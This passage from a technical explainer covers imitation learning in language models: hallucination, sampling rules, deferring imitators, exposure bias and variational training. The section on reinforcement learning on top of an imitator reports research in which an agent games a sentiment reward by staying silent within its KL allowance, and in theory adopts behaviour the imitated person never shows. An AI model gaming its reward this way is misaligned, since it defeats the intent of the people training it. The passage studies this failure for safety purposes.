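An imitator can also lack a fact that the person had. Suppose a person knows their friends' birthdays and always answers with a date, but the imitator has no information about one friend's birthday. It can spread all its probability evenly over 365 dates, or reserve some for "I don't know".

| Probability of "I don't know" | Average score, in nats | Answers with a wrong date |
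|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5.90 | 99.7% |
| 0.5 | −6.59 | 49.9% |
| 0.99 | −10.51 | 1.0% |

The best-scoring imitator almost always gives a wrong date, and does so as confidently as the person gives the right one. If the person said "I don't know" 30% of the time, the best imitator would also say it 30% of the time, regardless of what it had learned.

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They also prove a lower bound on such errors when the facts follow no pattern and the training data contains no mistakes. The bound depends on the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question appears with a real answer exactly once. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, a calibrated model should be wrong on at least about 20% of birthday questions. The singleton rate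 matters because when many facts appear only once, many others probably never appear.

The exact bound subtracts some corrections, including one of (35 + 6 log N)/√N for N training examples. This correction is 12 percentage points for a million examples and 0.2 for ten billion, so the theorem is informative mainly for very large datasets. Kalai and colleagues also stress that errors are not inevitable, since a system can answer a fixed list of questions correctly and say "I don't know" to everything else. But such a system is not calibrated to its training data, so it scores lower on the likelihood that an imitator's training maximizes.

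Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested how imitators answer questions beyond their knowledge. They expected a "blind guess", meaning that the model would fall back on the single distribution of answers that gives the lowest loss over all the unfamiliar training questions. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on two versions of a multiple-choice dataset. In one, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the other, half were B and half were C. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved toward an even spread over all four options, and the second's moved toward an even split between B and C.

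They found the same pattern with trivia questions. A model trained on only correct answers made up more answers as the questions became less familiar. A model trained to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions also said it to new unfamiliar questions. When the researchers instead attached the same number of "I don't know" answers to randomly chosen questions, how often the model said it no longer depended on how familiar the question was. An imitator therefore learns to admit ignorance in the right places only if its training answers express doubt where the imitator lacks knowledge, but people express doubt based on gaps in their own knowledge.

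Becker and colleagues confirmed the effect with longer answers. They broke human-written answers into separate claims and tested whether the untrained model could recall each one. It recalled 79% of the claims that required knowledge. They then varied the share of known claims in the training answers, keeping the questions and the number of refusals fixed, and asked each model for biographies of 500 people.

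| Known claims in training | Claims supported by evidence | Refusals out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 214 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 13 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 4 |

Training on claims that the model couldn't recall made it refuse less and invent more. However, the answers with only unknown claims were somewhat shorter, which Becker and colleagues did not control for, and they tested only one model on one dataset. Longer training alone is unlikely to fix the problem. According to *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), models start to hallucinate about unfamiliar people at the same time as they learn about the people in their training data.

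### Sampling more cautiously

A common way to address these problems without changing training is to avoid unlikely outputs when sampling. Lowering the temperature makes unlikely tokens less probable. Truncation excludes them entirely by sampling only from the k most likely tokens (top-k) or from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold p (top-p, or nucleus sampling).

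Both methods suppress improbable answers, whether or not the person would give them. In the previous section's example, the person says C 5% of the time and never says D, while imitator S says C 4.5% of the time and D 10%. If each answer is a single token, a temperature of 0.5 reduces D to 2.6% and C to 0.5%. Keeping only the three most likely answers removes C and keeps D. Cautious sampling also suppresses human mistakes. If a person makes a slip 5% of the time, a perfectly trained imitator makes it only 0.3% of the time at temperature 0.5.

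In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) measured how much of human behavior is lost to truncation. They ran five language models over human-written fiction, news and Wikipedia articles, and counted how often the writer's next token fell outside the set the sampler would keep.

| Sampling rule | Human tokens it could never produce |
|---|---|
| 10 likeliest tokens | 18.1% |
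| 50 likeliest tokens | 8.1% |
| Top 90% of probability | 8.0% |
| Top 95% of probability | 3.9% |

Under any of these rules, the forward KL from the writer to the sampler is infinite. A separate analysis with GPT-2 found that the rules excluded content words most often. The share of human tokens that each rule excluded was also close to the probability it removed, so on average writers used the models' improbable tokens about as often as the models predicted. That is evidence against treating those tokens as mostly junk, although Garcés Arias and colleagues caution that an average can hide errors in both directions. A rule that keeps every token above a fixed minimum probability excluded 4.2% of human tokens, compared with 4.7% for a top-p rule that kept about the same total probability, and it kept fewer than half as many candidate tokens on average.

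Variety lost in training is hard to restore by raising the temperature. Verine and colleagues distinguish precision, the share of a model's outputs that are plausible as human outputs, from recall, the share of human outputs that the model covers. In most contexts people would use only a small fraction of the vocabulary, but a language model gives every token some probability. Raising the temperature shifts probability to the many unacceptable tokens, which lowers precision and, beyond some point, recall as well. In *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026), repeated sampling from one model gave nearly identical judgments at every temperature from 0 to 2, while people's judgments differed. The model gave almost all its probability to one response, so raising the temperature had little effect.

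The case for cautious sampling has also weakened as models have improved. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) compared sampling rules on mathematics and knowledge questions. Among models whose accuracy held steady between temperatures 0.7 and 1.3, no truncation rule beat plain sampling at 0.7 or 1.0. Truncation helped only models whose accuracy collapsed as the temperature rose. These tests measured accuracy. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) used a measure closer to fidelity and found that, at temperature 1, the variety of the models' vocabulary came reasonably close to that of human text.

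### Asking the human when plausible models disagree

A different reply is to let the imitator hand some decisions back to the person. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed such an imitator and proved how closely it follows the human. It is Bayesian, which means that it keeps a list of possible models of the person, each with a weight that rises when the model predicts the person's acts well. At every step it does the following:

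1. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. The designer chooses α, and a smaller α keeps more models.
2. For each possible act, it takes the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives.
3. It takes each act with that lowest probability, and asks the human to choose with whatever probability is left over.

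If one model gives yes 0.8 and no 0.2, and another gives yes 0.6 and no 0.4, the imitator uses the lowest probability for each answer. It says yes with probability 0.6 and no with probability 0.2, and asks with the remaining 0.2. In the birthday example, if it keeps 365 models that are each certain of a different date, the lowest probability for every date is zero, so it always asks.

As long as the true model of the person is among those kept, the imitator never chooses an act on its own with more than the person's probability. Including the times when it asks, the total probability of an act is at most 1 + θ times the person's, where θ is the probability of asking at that step. An act that the person would never take therefore has probability zero. The true model is kept forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. The imitator asks less over time, because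 the sum of θ³ over all steps has a finite expected value. Another theorem bounds the chance of any event that would be unlikely if the person acted throughout, provided that the world's response to an act doesn't depend on who chose it. This bound shrinks slowly as the event gets rarer, roughly with the cube of the logarithm of its rarity.

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. The imitator started with about half a million possible models of the agent and α = 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times per run, or for roughly 4% of the actual recommendations, and no client ever quit. This is far better than the theory guarantees. If all the models start with equal weight, the proven limit on the sum of θ³ is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, which is too large to be useful for 32,768 steps.

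The guarantee has other drawbacks. A human must remain available, the designer must choose α without knowing w, and, most importantly, the list must contain an exact model of the person. If none of the imitator's models can solve Sudoku, the guarantee doesn't hold there, and if those models agree on a wrong answer, the imitator won't ask the human. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an exact match is often unrealistic and leave the approximate case open.

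### Optimizing on top of an imitator

Developers often use an imitator as a starting point for reinforcement learning instead of sampling from it directly. They train the new system, the agent, to earn a reward, with a penalty for moving away from the imitator, measured by KL(agent||imitator). They hope that an agent close to an imitator of trusted people will do nothing those people wouldn't do.

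*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this hope can fail. In the earlier example, the imitator takes a forbidden act one time in a thousand. An agent that learns to take the act every time has a KL divergence from the imitator of only log 1000, or 6.9 nats, which is within an allowance of 10 nats. Its KL divergence from the person is infinite, because the person never takes the act. An error that adds only 0.001 nats to the imitator's training loss therefore lets an agent that gains from the act take it every time without exceeding the allowance.

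More training data may not close the gap. Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator that assigns weight to every computable model of the person, with more weight on shorter programs. For each model, there is another that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and then starts to pursue the reward. If the event and the reward are simple to describe, the second program is only slightly longer. Both predict the data so far equally well, so the data can't separate them. If the extra code is 20 bits long, the reward-seeking models keep at least about a millionth of the total weight, and the agent can follow them with a KL divergence from the imitator of at most about 14 nats. Simple events that have never happened become rarer as data accumulates, but extremely slowly.

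They looked for the same effect in Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, Mixtral played the student, and the agent was rewarded for positive sentiment in the student's replies. The agent had a fixed KL limit for the whole conversation. With a limit of 20 nats, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the sentiment model scored as neutral (0.5 out of 1). The agent used most of its limit in the first few replies, because once the conversation had gone silent, Mixtral itself predicted more silence. With a limit of 10 nats, the agent did the same less consistently.

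An allowance of 10 nats permits behavior that the imitator produces about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubted that teachers kept answering with silence in even that small a share of real conversations. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, rated Mixtral's own teacher above the 20-nat agent in 89% of comparisons. The experiment tests only part of the theory, because silence was simple for reasons unrelated to its reward, but it shows that a limit on KL per token can mislead. When the researchers made the conversations longer without raising the total allowance, the KL per token fell but silent replies became no less frequent.

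Cohen and colleagues propose measuring the agent's KL from the deferring imitator instead. At least while the true model is on its list, that imitator gives no act more probability than the person does, so a limit on the KL from the imitator also limits the KL from the person. The agent would sometimes have to stop and ask for help. Nobody has tested the proposal on a language model, because the ideal version is impossible to compute and there is no known practical approximation. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might be a start, but they hesitate to recommend one where a catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the plausible models of the person.

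## Small errors that build up over a long output

Teacher forcing trains the imitator to continue the person's words, but in use the imitator continues its own. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Suppose an imitator of a letter writer produces an odd word in its second sentence. The training letters contain nothing like the text so far, so the imitator's next prediction is less reliable. Another odd word becomes more likely, and it would take the text still further from the training letters. Huszár wrote that the recurrent networks of 2015 often went on to produce a seemingly random string of symbols after one unlikely stretch.

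*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes a clear case of errors building up in the video game Super Mario Bros. The researchers trained a controller on recordings of a planning program that plays almost perfectly. The planner always jumps well before it reaches an obstacle, so the recordings never show Mario standing against one. Under the trained controller, Mario often got stuck against obstacles. Collecting more recordings didn't help, because the planner never got stuck.

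### How fast the errors can grow

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classical analysis. Suppose that, in situations the person reaches, the imitator chooses a different act with probability ε at each step, and that each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. Over k steps, the imitator's expected total penalty is then at most k²ε higher than the person's, because the chance of at least one mistake is at most kε and a mistake can affect up to k steps.

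Errors can grow this fast. Ross and colleagues cite a formula by Kääriäinen for a sequence-prediction problem. A simple case that fits it is a person who always writes ABABAB and so on. The imitator has learned to write whichever letter differs from the previous one, but one time in a thousand it repeats the letter instead. Once it repeats a letter, every letter it writes is wrong until another repeat puts it back in step with the person.

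| Letters written | Expected slips | Expected wrong letters | Ross and Bagnell's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 17.7 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 284 | 1,000 |

Doubling the length from 100 to 200 letters doubles the slips but almost quadruples the wrong letters.

How bad this is depends on what counts as an error. Someone who reads ABAABAB sees one doubled letter, not four wrong ones. The chance that the imitator's whole output is one the person could have written is 90% for 100 letters and 37% for 1,000. This chance depends only on the number of slips. The other factor of k comes from counting every letter after a slip as an error. For fidelity, the distance between the imitator's distribution of whole outputs and the person's is a more basic measure than the number of wrong letters.

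### When length makes no difference

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the choice of loss affects how well plain imitation of recorded behaviour does over long tasks. Many researchers had taken the k² result to mean that such imitation must do badly, but the k² growth applies to training that only counts how often the imitator picks the wrong action. Maximum likelihood uses more information, because raising the log-probability of every token under teacher forcing is the same as raising the log-probability of whole outputs.

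In the ABAB example, an imitator that gets one letter in a thousand wrong has a log-likelihood 1 nat lower on each 1,000-letter recording than an imitator that follows the rule exactly. After 20 recordings, the exact imitator's likelihood is about 500 million times higher. Errors have more chances to occur in longer outputs, but longer recordings also provide more evidence during training against an imitator that makes them.

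Foster and colleagues state their guarantee in terms of Hellinger distance. Its square is a sum over all possible outputs:

H²(p, q) = Σ (√p(y|x) − √q(y|x))²

The squared distance is 0 when the imitator matches the person and 2 when they have no outputs in common. Swapping p and q doesn't change it. Of the two imitators compared earlier, S, which adds a behaviour 10% of the time, has a squared distance of 0.103, and T, which drops a behaviour that the person shows 5% of the time, has one of 0.051.

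Let Π be the set of models that training can choose from, |Π| the number of models in it, and n the number of recorded outputs. If Π contains an exact model of the person, then with probability at least 1 − δ the model with the highest likelihood satisfies

H²(p, q) ≤ 2 · log(|Π|/δ) / n

The length of the outputs doesn't appear. With a million candidate models, 10,000 recorded outputs and δ = 0.01, the limit is 0.0037.

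This limit applies to any feature of a whole output, such as ending in an insult. The person and the imitator produce outputs with that feature at rates that differ by at most H, about 6 percentage points here. The limit is tighter for things the person never does. Every output that contains such an act adds its full probability under q to the sum, so the probability that the imitator does it anywhere in an output is at most H², or 0.37%.

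Foster and colleagues also bound the imitator's performance on a task. If the person always does the same thing in the same situation, the imitator's expected reward is at most 4R · H² below the person's, where R is the largest possible total reward. If each step is worth up to 1, R equals the length k, and the shortfall grows at most in proportion to the length instead of its square.

The proof depends on the first moment when the imitator and the person would act differently. Until then, both have been through exactly the same situations, so the chance that they ever disagree is the same whether the person or the imitator is acting. An error rate measured on the person's recordings therefore carries over to the imitator's own runs.

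The guarantee is weaker when the person's behaviour varies. The shortfall can then shrink only with the square root of the number of recordings, and if each step is worth up to 1, the number needed can still grow with the square of the length. Foster and colleagues proved that no method can avoid this in general, even if it can question the person during training.

Another condition is that log |Π| does not grow with the length. It stays fixed when the imitator uses the same parameters at every step, as language models do, but grows when each step has a separate model. A neural network has infinitely many possible parameter settings, so the theory replaces |Π| with a count of the settings that behave noticeably differently. For a simple linear model with d parameters, the squared distance is then roughly d/n.

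Foster and colleagues tested the theory by training neural networks to imitate expert networks of the same design, so an exact match was always possible. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the performance gap between imitator and expert didn't grow with the length of the task. It did grow when the task was to close a series of open brackets in the right order. They attributed this to the expert network, which had to be more complex to handle longer bracket sequences, and a measure of its complexity did rise with length.

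### When no available model matches the person

The misspecified case matters more for imitating people, because a human is unlikely to be in the imitator's model class. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) compared the trained imitator with the best model in the class by taking the ratio of their squared Hellinger distances from the person. For maximum likelihood, this ratio can grow in proportion to the length of the output, even with unlimited data.

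The proof is a small example with only two available models. The version here uses round numbers and replaces the abstract tokens with languages. A person answers 999 questions in a thousand by reciting a fixed English text, and the remaining one by reciting a fixed Welsh text of the same length. The English-only imitator recites the English text perfectly but gives each correct Welsh token a probability of 0.1. The bilingual imitator recites both texts perfectly, except that on a particular fifth of the questions, all of which call for English, it gets the first token wrong one time in five and then continues correctly.

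| | English-only imitator | Bilingual imitator |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss with 10-token texts, in nats | 0.023 | 0.045 |
| Average loss with 100-token texts, in nats | 0.230 | 0.045 |
| Outputs that differ from the person's | 0.1% | 4% |

With 10-token texts, maximum likelihood selects the English-only imitator, the more faithful of the two. With texts of 20 tokens or more, it selects the bilingual one, whose outputs are wrong 40 times as often. More data can't change this, because these are the losses on unlimited data. If the English-only imitator gave the Welsh tokens a probability much smaller than 0.1, maximum likelihood would not select it even if its share of wrong outputs were far lower.

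The failure in this example comes from forward KL's heavy penalty on omissions. The loss adds a penalty for each of the English-only imitator's 100 missing tokens, even though an answer can be wrong only once. Unlike in the ABAB case, neither imitator drifts off course.

Rohatgi and colleagues then asked whether a better loss for each token would help. They proved that any method that fits the steps one at a time, each with its own parameters, can produce an error larger than the best available model's by a factor proportional to the output's length. This holds even for some methods that question the person during training. The result has limited practical importance because, in their construction, the best model's squared distance from the person is 2⁻ᵏ for an output of k tokens. For 100 tokens that is about 10⁻³⁰, and an error 100 times as large would still be too small to notice. They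 describe finding a stronger construction as an open problem.

A method that compares whole outputs can avoid the dependence on length. Rohatgi and colleagues adapted one from statistics, the ρ-estimator, which chooses the imitator q that does best against its strongest rival q′ in the same class:

minimize over q the maximum over q′ of Σᵢ τ(q(yᵢ|xᵢ) / q′(yᵢ|xᵢ)), where τ(u) = (1 − √u) / (1 + √u)

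The score τ lies between −1 and 1, and is positive when the rival gives the person's answer more probability. For one question in a thousand, the 100-token Welsh text makes the English-only imitator's score against the bilingual one almost exactly 1. On the 20% of questions where the bilingual imitator is unreliable, the English-only imitator's score is −0.056. The average is 0.001 · 1 − 0.2 · 0.056, or about −0.010, so the method correctly chooses the English-only imitator. Replacing τ(u) with −log u would turn the method back into maximum likelihood.

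The ρ-estimator's search for the strongest rival resembles the adversarial game, in which the discriminator looks for evidence against the imitator. But the ρ-estimator needs only recorded answers, not samples from the imitator. With enough data, its squared distance from the person is at most 68 times that of the best available model, regardless of the output's length. The constant comes from the proof and is probably larger than necessary.

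Nobody has a practical way to run the method on a large model, because the score involves the product of all the token ratios in an output and the search has to minimize and maximize at once. Rohatgi and colleagues also proved that, under a standard assumption from cryptography, no polynomial-time algorithm can keep the factor nearly independent of length in the worst case. This holds even for a much simpler class of models, in which the features are fixed and only their weights can change. The assumption is that finding a hidden rule in noisy bits takes a very long time.

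The proof does not rule out a factor that grows more slowly than the length. For a vocabulary of two tokens, Rohatgi and colleagues designed an algorithm that learns blocks of tokens together. With blocks of K tokens, the factor falls to about k/K, but the computation grows very fast with K. These are worst-case results, so imitating a particular person with a particular language model may be much easier.

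### Whether errors accumulate in language models

Experiments on text gave conflicting answers about whether errors build up. *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (He et al., 2021) had language models continue openings written by people and openings written by the models themselves. If exposure bias were severe, the human openings should have led to much better continuations. The difference was small and didn't seem to grow as the text went on, and the models showed some ability to recover from poor openings. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora et al., 2022) found that errors did accumulate and linked this to poor text.

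The two studies measured different things. *DistillLens* (2026), a paper on training small models to copy large ones, sets out the measure that Arora and colleagues proposed. It adds up the imitator's errors over an output:

R(k) = Σₜ E[log p(wₜ|x, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) − log q(wₜ|x, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)]

In the sum R, the earlier tokens w₁, …, wₜ₋₁ come from the imitator, and the token wₜ comes from the model it is copying. Computing the same sum with all the tokens from the copied model gives the error without exposure bias. If this error is 2 nats over 100 tokens and R is 3 nats, the excess error is 50%.

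An imitator can recover in He and colleagues' sense and still have a large excess error, because after an odd sentence it may return to fluent text that the person would not have written. Good continuations are therefore only weak evidence that the imitation is faithful. Excess error is the more relevant measure, but calculating it requires p for text that the imitator wrote, so researchers can do this only when the imitator copies another model, not a person.

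Surveys and measurements from 2025 and 2026 have not settled how large the effect is in ordinary text. *Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?* (2026) cites analyses that link exposure bias to hallucination in translation, and one that questions how large the bias is in open-ended writing. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) measured exposure bias in a model trained to imitate a larger model that handles both images and text. On 1,000 held-out responses of more than 100 tokens, the accumulated error was larger when the model continued its own text than when it continued the reference text, and the gap widened with length. But both errors are running totals, so the gap would widen even if continuing its own text added the same amount of error at every token. If the errors compounded, the gap would grow faster than the length.

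The effect looks larger outside ordinary text generation. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) trained a model to remove noise from recordings by predicting tokens that represent sound. All the quality measures dropped considerably when the model had to continue from its own tokens. The model predicts several tokens at once for each moment of sound, which makes it more likely that at least one is wrong. Adding a refinement step closed much of the gap.

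*MemDLM* (2026) studied diffusion language models, which start from a fully masked answer and fill it in over several passes. It compared the model's loss on the reference answer when the model had filled in part of the answer itself with its loss when that part came from the reference. The ratio of the two losses rose steeply as more of the answer was filled in. Some of that rise may not be due to error, because if the model has begun a different but equally human answer, the reference's words are no longer the right ones to predict.

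Some theoretical work assumes that errors accumulate. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) analyses how quickly the chance of an acceptable output falls with length if later tokens never undo an earlier error. This assumption is reasonable for a wrong digit in a calculation, but it rules out the recovery that He and colleagues observed.

### Scheduled sampling

One remedy is to include the imitator's own outputs in the text it learns to continue. Bengio and colleagues introduced a way to do this in 2015, called scheduled sampling. At each position in a human sentence, the training program randomly either keeps the person's token or replaces it with one sampled from the imitator. Either way, it trains the imitator to predict the person's next token. The program keeps all the human tokens at first and gradually replaces more of them. The method contributed to the winning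 entry in a 2015 image-captioning competition.

Huszár proved that scheduled sampling learns the wrong distribution, however much data it has. Suppose a person writes "New York" half the time and "Los Angeles" the other half. When a training example contains "Los Angeles", scheduled sampling can replace "Los" with the imitator's own sample, "New", and then train the imitator to follow "New" with "Angeles".

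If the program replaces every first word, the first word no longer helps predict the second. The best-scoring imitator ignores it and writes "New York", "New Angeles", "Los York" and "Los Angeles" a quarter of the time each. If the program keeps half of the first words, the best-scoring imitator follows "New" with "York" three times in four, so a quarter of its outputs are still places that don't exist. In general, the objective favours an imitator that learns which words are common at each position and relies less on the words before them. Such an imitator recovers well from its mistakes, but only because its earlier words have little effect on what it writes next.

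Huszár speculated that the method might have won the competition because its developers stopped training early, when the imitator happened to have reached a good solution but had not yet converged to the wrong one.

### Professor forcing

*Professor Forcing* (Lamb, Goyal and colleagues, 2016) keeps the likelihood objective and adds a discriminator. The discriminator receives the imitator's outputs and internal activity, and learns to classify whether the imitator is reading human text or continuing its own. The imitator trains to raise the likelihood of the human text and to make its activity in the two modes hard to tell apart. The activity consists of continuous numbers, so the discriminator's gradient can pass through it, which it can't do with discrete tokens.

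This objective avoids the flaw in scheduled sampling. If the imitator matches the person exactly, its text has the same distribution as the human text, so its activity has the same distribution in both modes. A perfect imitator therefore does as well as possible on both parts of the objective.

The gains were modest. On a standard collection of news text, the loss per character on validation data fell from 1.50 to 1.48 bits, while training took three times as long. When the models predicted words instead of characters, Lamb and colleagues saw no difference. They suggested that the method helps more when the model has to keep track of information over many steps, as it does with characters. In a model that generated vocal sounds, the average internal states of the two modes moved 40% closer together. The method was designed to do this, but a model can work similarly in both modes and still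 imitate the person poorly.

### Asking the person about the imitator's mistakes

Another remedy is to find out what the person would do in the situations that the imitator gets itself into. Ross and colleagues designed a method called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, that does this in rounds:

1. Record the person and train an imitator on the recordings.
2. Let the imitator act, and record the situations it gets into.
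3. Ask the person what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new imitator on everything, and return to step 2.

In early rounds, the person can take control part of the time, so that a poor imitator doesn't fill the data with situations a better one would never meet. After the last round, the developer keeps the imitator that does best on validation data.

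Suppose an imitator errs with probability ε in the situations it creates, and a single error adds at most u to the total loss if the person then takes over. The extra loss over k steps is then at most ukε. If the person can recover quickly from any mistake, u is small and the extra loss grows at most in proportion to the length. But u can be as large as k if one mistake ruins everything that follows, and the bound is then no better than Ross and Bagnell's.

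Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off. A human driver supplied the steering. An imitator trained only on the human's laps didn't improve with more laps, because the laps were all alike and didn't show how to recover. With DAgger, which used about one lap of data per round, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. With an earlier method by Ross and Bagnell, which mixes the imitators from different rounds, the kart still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

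This result is compatible with the theorem of Foster and colleagues that questioning the person has no general advantage, because the theorem assumes an exact model of the person. The racing imitator calculated its steering as a weighted sum of the colours in a 25-by-19-pixel image, and such a sum can hardly match a human driver. When the model cannot match the person exactly (misspecification), it helps to choose which situations the imitator gets right. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) also credits interactive training with making recovery from mistakes possible, and studies how recordings can widen the range of situations from which the imitator practises.

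Foster and colleagues also constructed a case in which questioning the person helps even though an exact model is available. The person's first act follows a very complicated pattern, but correcting a wrong first act is simple. An imitator that can ask questions learns the correction without needing to learn the pattern. It earns as much reward as the person, but its first acts still imitate the person's poorly.

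DAgger is harder to apply to writing than to driving. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues note in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) that interactive methods require repeated access to the person. For text, the person would have to read thousands of half-finished answers and supply the next words of each. The task can also be artificial, because the imitator may have begun an answer that the person would never begin. In that case, p contains no information about how the person would continue, and the person may want to start again.

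### Reverse KL on the imitator's own outputs

When the imitator copies another language model, that model can label the imitator's output. In this method, called on-policy distillation, the imitator writes an answer and the copied model gives its probability for each token. Training then lowers the reverse KL, which averages over the imitator's own answers. This addresses exposure bias directly, because the imitator gets a correction for every token it produces. Each correction also uses the whole of p for the next token, so it carries more information than one sampled token.

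People can't supply these probabilities. They can say which word they would choose next, but not that they would choose it with probability 0.03. Recorded answers are no substitute, because they give probability zero to anything new that the imitator writes.

A developer could instead train one model on the recordings by maximum likelihood and use its probabilities in place of the person's. The imitator would then learn to imitate that model, including its mistakes. Another option is to use a discriminator, which requires samples from the person but not the person's probabilities.

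Rohatgi and colleagues ran into the same obstacle. They removed the harm that very small probabilities do to maximum likelihood by mixing a little of the person's probability for each token into the imitator's. This method works for copying a model but not a human.

### An imitator that learns from its own guesses

An imitator can go wrong even when it predicts the recordings as well as possible. *Shaking the Foundations* (Ortega et al., 2021) traces this to the imitator treating its own actions as evidence of what the person knew.

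Suppose a doctor sees a test result that shows whether a patient has illness A or illness B, which are equally common. The doctor always prescribes the right drug. It fails to help 10% of patients in the first week, but the doctor continues it anyway. The wrong drug would fail to help 90%. The imitator sees the prescriptions and the patients' progress, but not the test results.

For the first prescription, the imitator can only choose each drug half the time. Suppose it chooses drug A, and the patient doesn't improve. Its choice was random and gives no evidence about the illness, so the chance that the patient has illness B is now 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1), or 90%. But in the recordings, every patient who received drug A had illness A, and the doctor never changed the drug. The imitator therefore always continues drug A, and overall half of its patients get the wrong drug and stay on it.

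The held-out loss doesn't reveal the problem. It is 0.69 nats for the first prescription, which is unavoidable without the test result, and zero for every later one. Spencer and colleagues report that practitioners have often seen this gap between held-out error and performance in use when imitators take previous actions as inputs. Foster and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the person acts only on information the imitator also has.

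Hidden knowledge causes less trouble when nothing outside the imitator responds to what it does. If the imitator writes a whole case history, including the patient's progress, it can match the distribution of the doctor's case histories exactly. The mismatch appears when the next line comes from a real patient, whose illness doesn't depend on the imitator's guess. The same mismatch can arise in conversation, because the other speaker may know facts that the imitator has only guessed. *Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?* studies a related problem in models that judge a speaker's emotion while a recording plays, where an earlier judgment can bias later ones.

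Ortega and colleagues propose that an imitator should treat its own acts as interventions, meaning choices that change the world but carry no information about its hidden facts. It would then draw conclusions only from what it observes in response, such as the patient's failure to improve. Swamy and colleagues showed in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (2022) that training on the imitator's own runs can also solve the problem. Imitators trained only on recordings often repeated their previous acts, while those trained on their own runs learned to recover from a poor start. In the medical example, the doctor would review the imitator's patients using their test results. The doctor would change the drug for nine in ten of those who hadn't improved in the first week, and the next imitator would learn to do the same.

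## Variational training, and behaviour that is easy to produce but hard to score

The doctor's imitator went wrong because the recordings left out a test result. Recordings also nearly always leave out the thinking that came before the words. Someone who turns down an invitation may have compared several excuses first, but the record contains only "No, sorry". In variational training, the latent variable z stands for this unrecorded thinking. The objective scores only the answer, so z doesn't have to resemble anything the person thought.

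### Deriving the variational bound

A variational imitator has three parts:

- The prior, q(z|x), picks a hidden step from the question alone.
- The decoder, q(y|x, z), writes the answer.
- The recognition model is the helper distribution r(z|x, y), which only training needs.

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, showed how to train such a model, the variational autoencoder, with ordinary gradient methods.

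The derivation starts from the true posterior, q(z|x, y), which is the probability that the imitator picked z, given that it wrote y. By Bayes' rule it equals q(z|x) · q(y|x, z) / q(y|x). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives, for every z,

log q(y|x) = log q(y|x, z) + log q(z|x) − log q(z|x, y)

The left side doesn't depend on z, so the right side keeps the same value when averaged over any distribution of z. Averaging over r, and both adding and subtracting log r(z|x, y), gives

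log q(y|x) = E_r[log q(y|x, z)] − KL(r(z|x, y)||q(z|x)) + KL(r(z|x, y)||q(z|x, y))

The variational bound is the decoder's average score minus the KL between the recognition model and the prior. A program can estimate both terms from samples of z. The log-likelihood equals this bound plus the KL between the recognition model and the true posterior. A program can't compute this last KL, because the true posterior depends on the unknown q(y|x). But a KL is never negative, so the bound is at most the log-likelihood.

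Suppose the imitator of the invited person is "busy" with probability 0.3 and "free" otherwise. It says no with probability 0.9 when busy and 0.2 when free. The total probability of a no is 0.3 · 0.9 + 0.7 · 0.2 = 0.41, and its logarithm is −0.892. After a no, the true posterior probability of "busy" is 0.27/0.41, or 0.66.

| Recognition model's probability of "busy" | Decoder's average score | KL from the prior | Bound | Gap |
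|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 (same as the prior) | −1.158 | 0 | −1.158 | 0.267 |
| 0.66 (the true posterior) | −0.619 | 0.273 | −0.892 | 0 |
| 0.90 | −0.256 | 0.794 | −1.050 | 0.158 |

A recognition model that is too sure of itself improves the decoder's score but pays more for moving away from the prior.

### Deviations that the bound leaves cheap

Averaged over the person's answers, the bound is

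E_p[log p(y|x)] − KL(p||q) − E_p[KL(r(z|x, y)||q(z|x, y))]

Variational training minimizes the sum of the forward KL and the average gap between the log-likelihood and its lower bound, so it still barely penalizes an imitator for errors that forward KL barely penalizes, such as rarely doing something the person never does. The bound is also harder to interpret than a plain likelihood, because a low value can come from a poor imitator or a poor recognition model.

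When two imitators match the person equally well, maximum likelihood scores them equally, but the gap makes variational training favour the one whose hidden steps are easier to infer from its answers. Variational training even favours a less faithful imitator if the gap shrinks by more than the forward KL grows.

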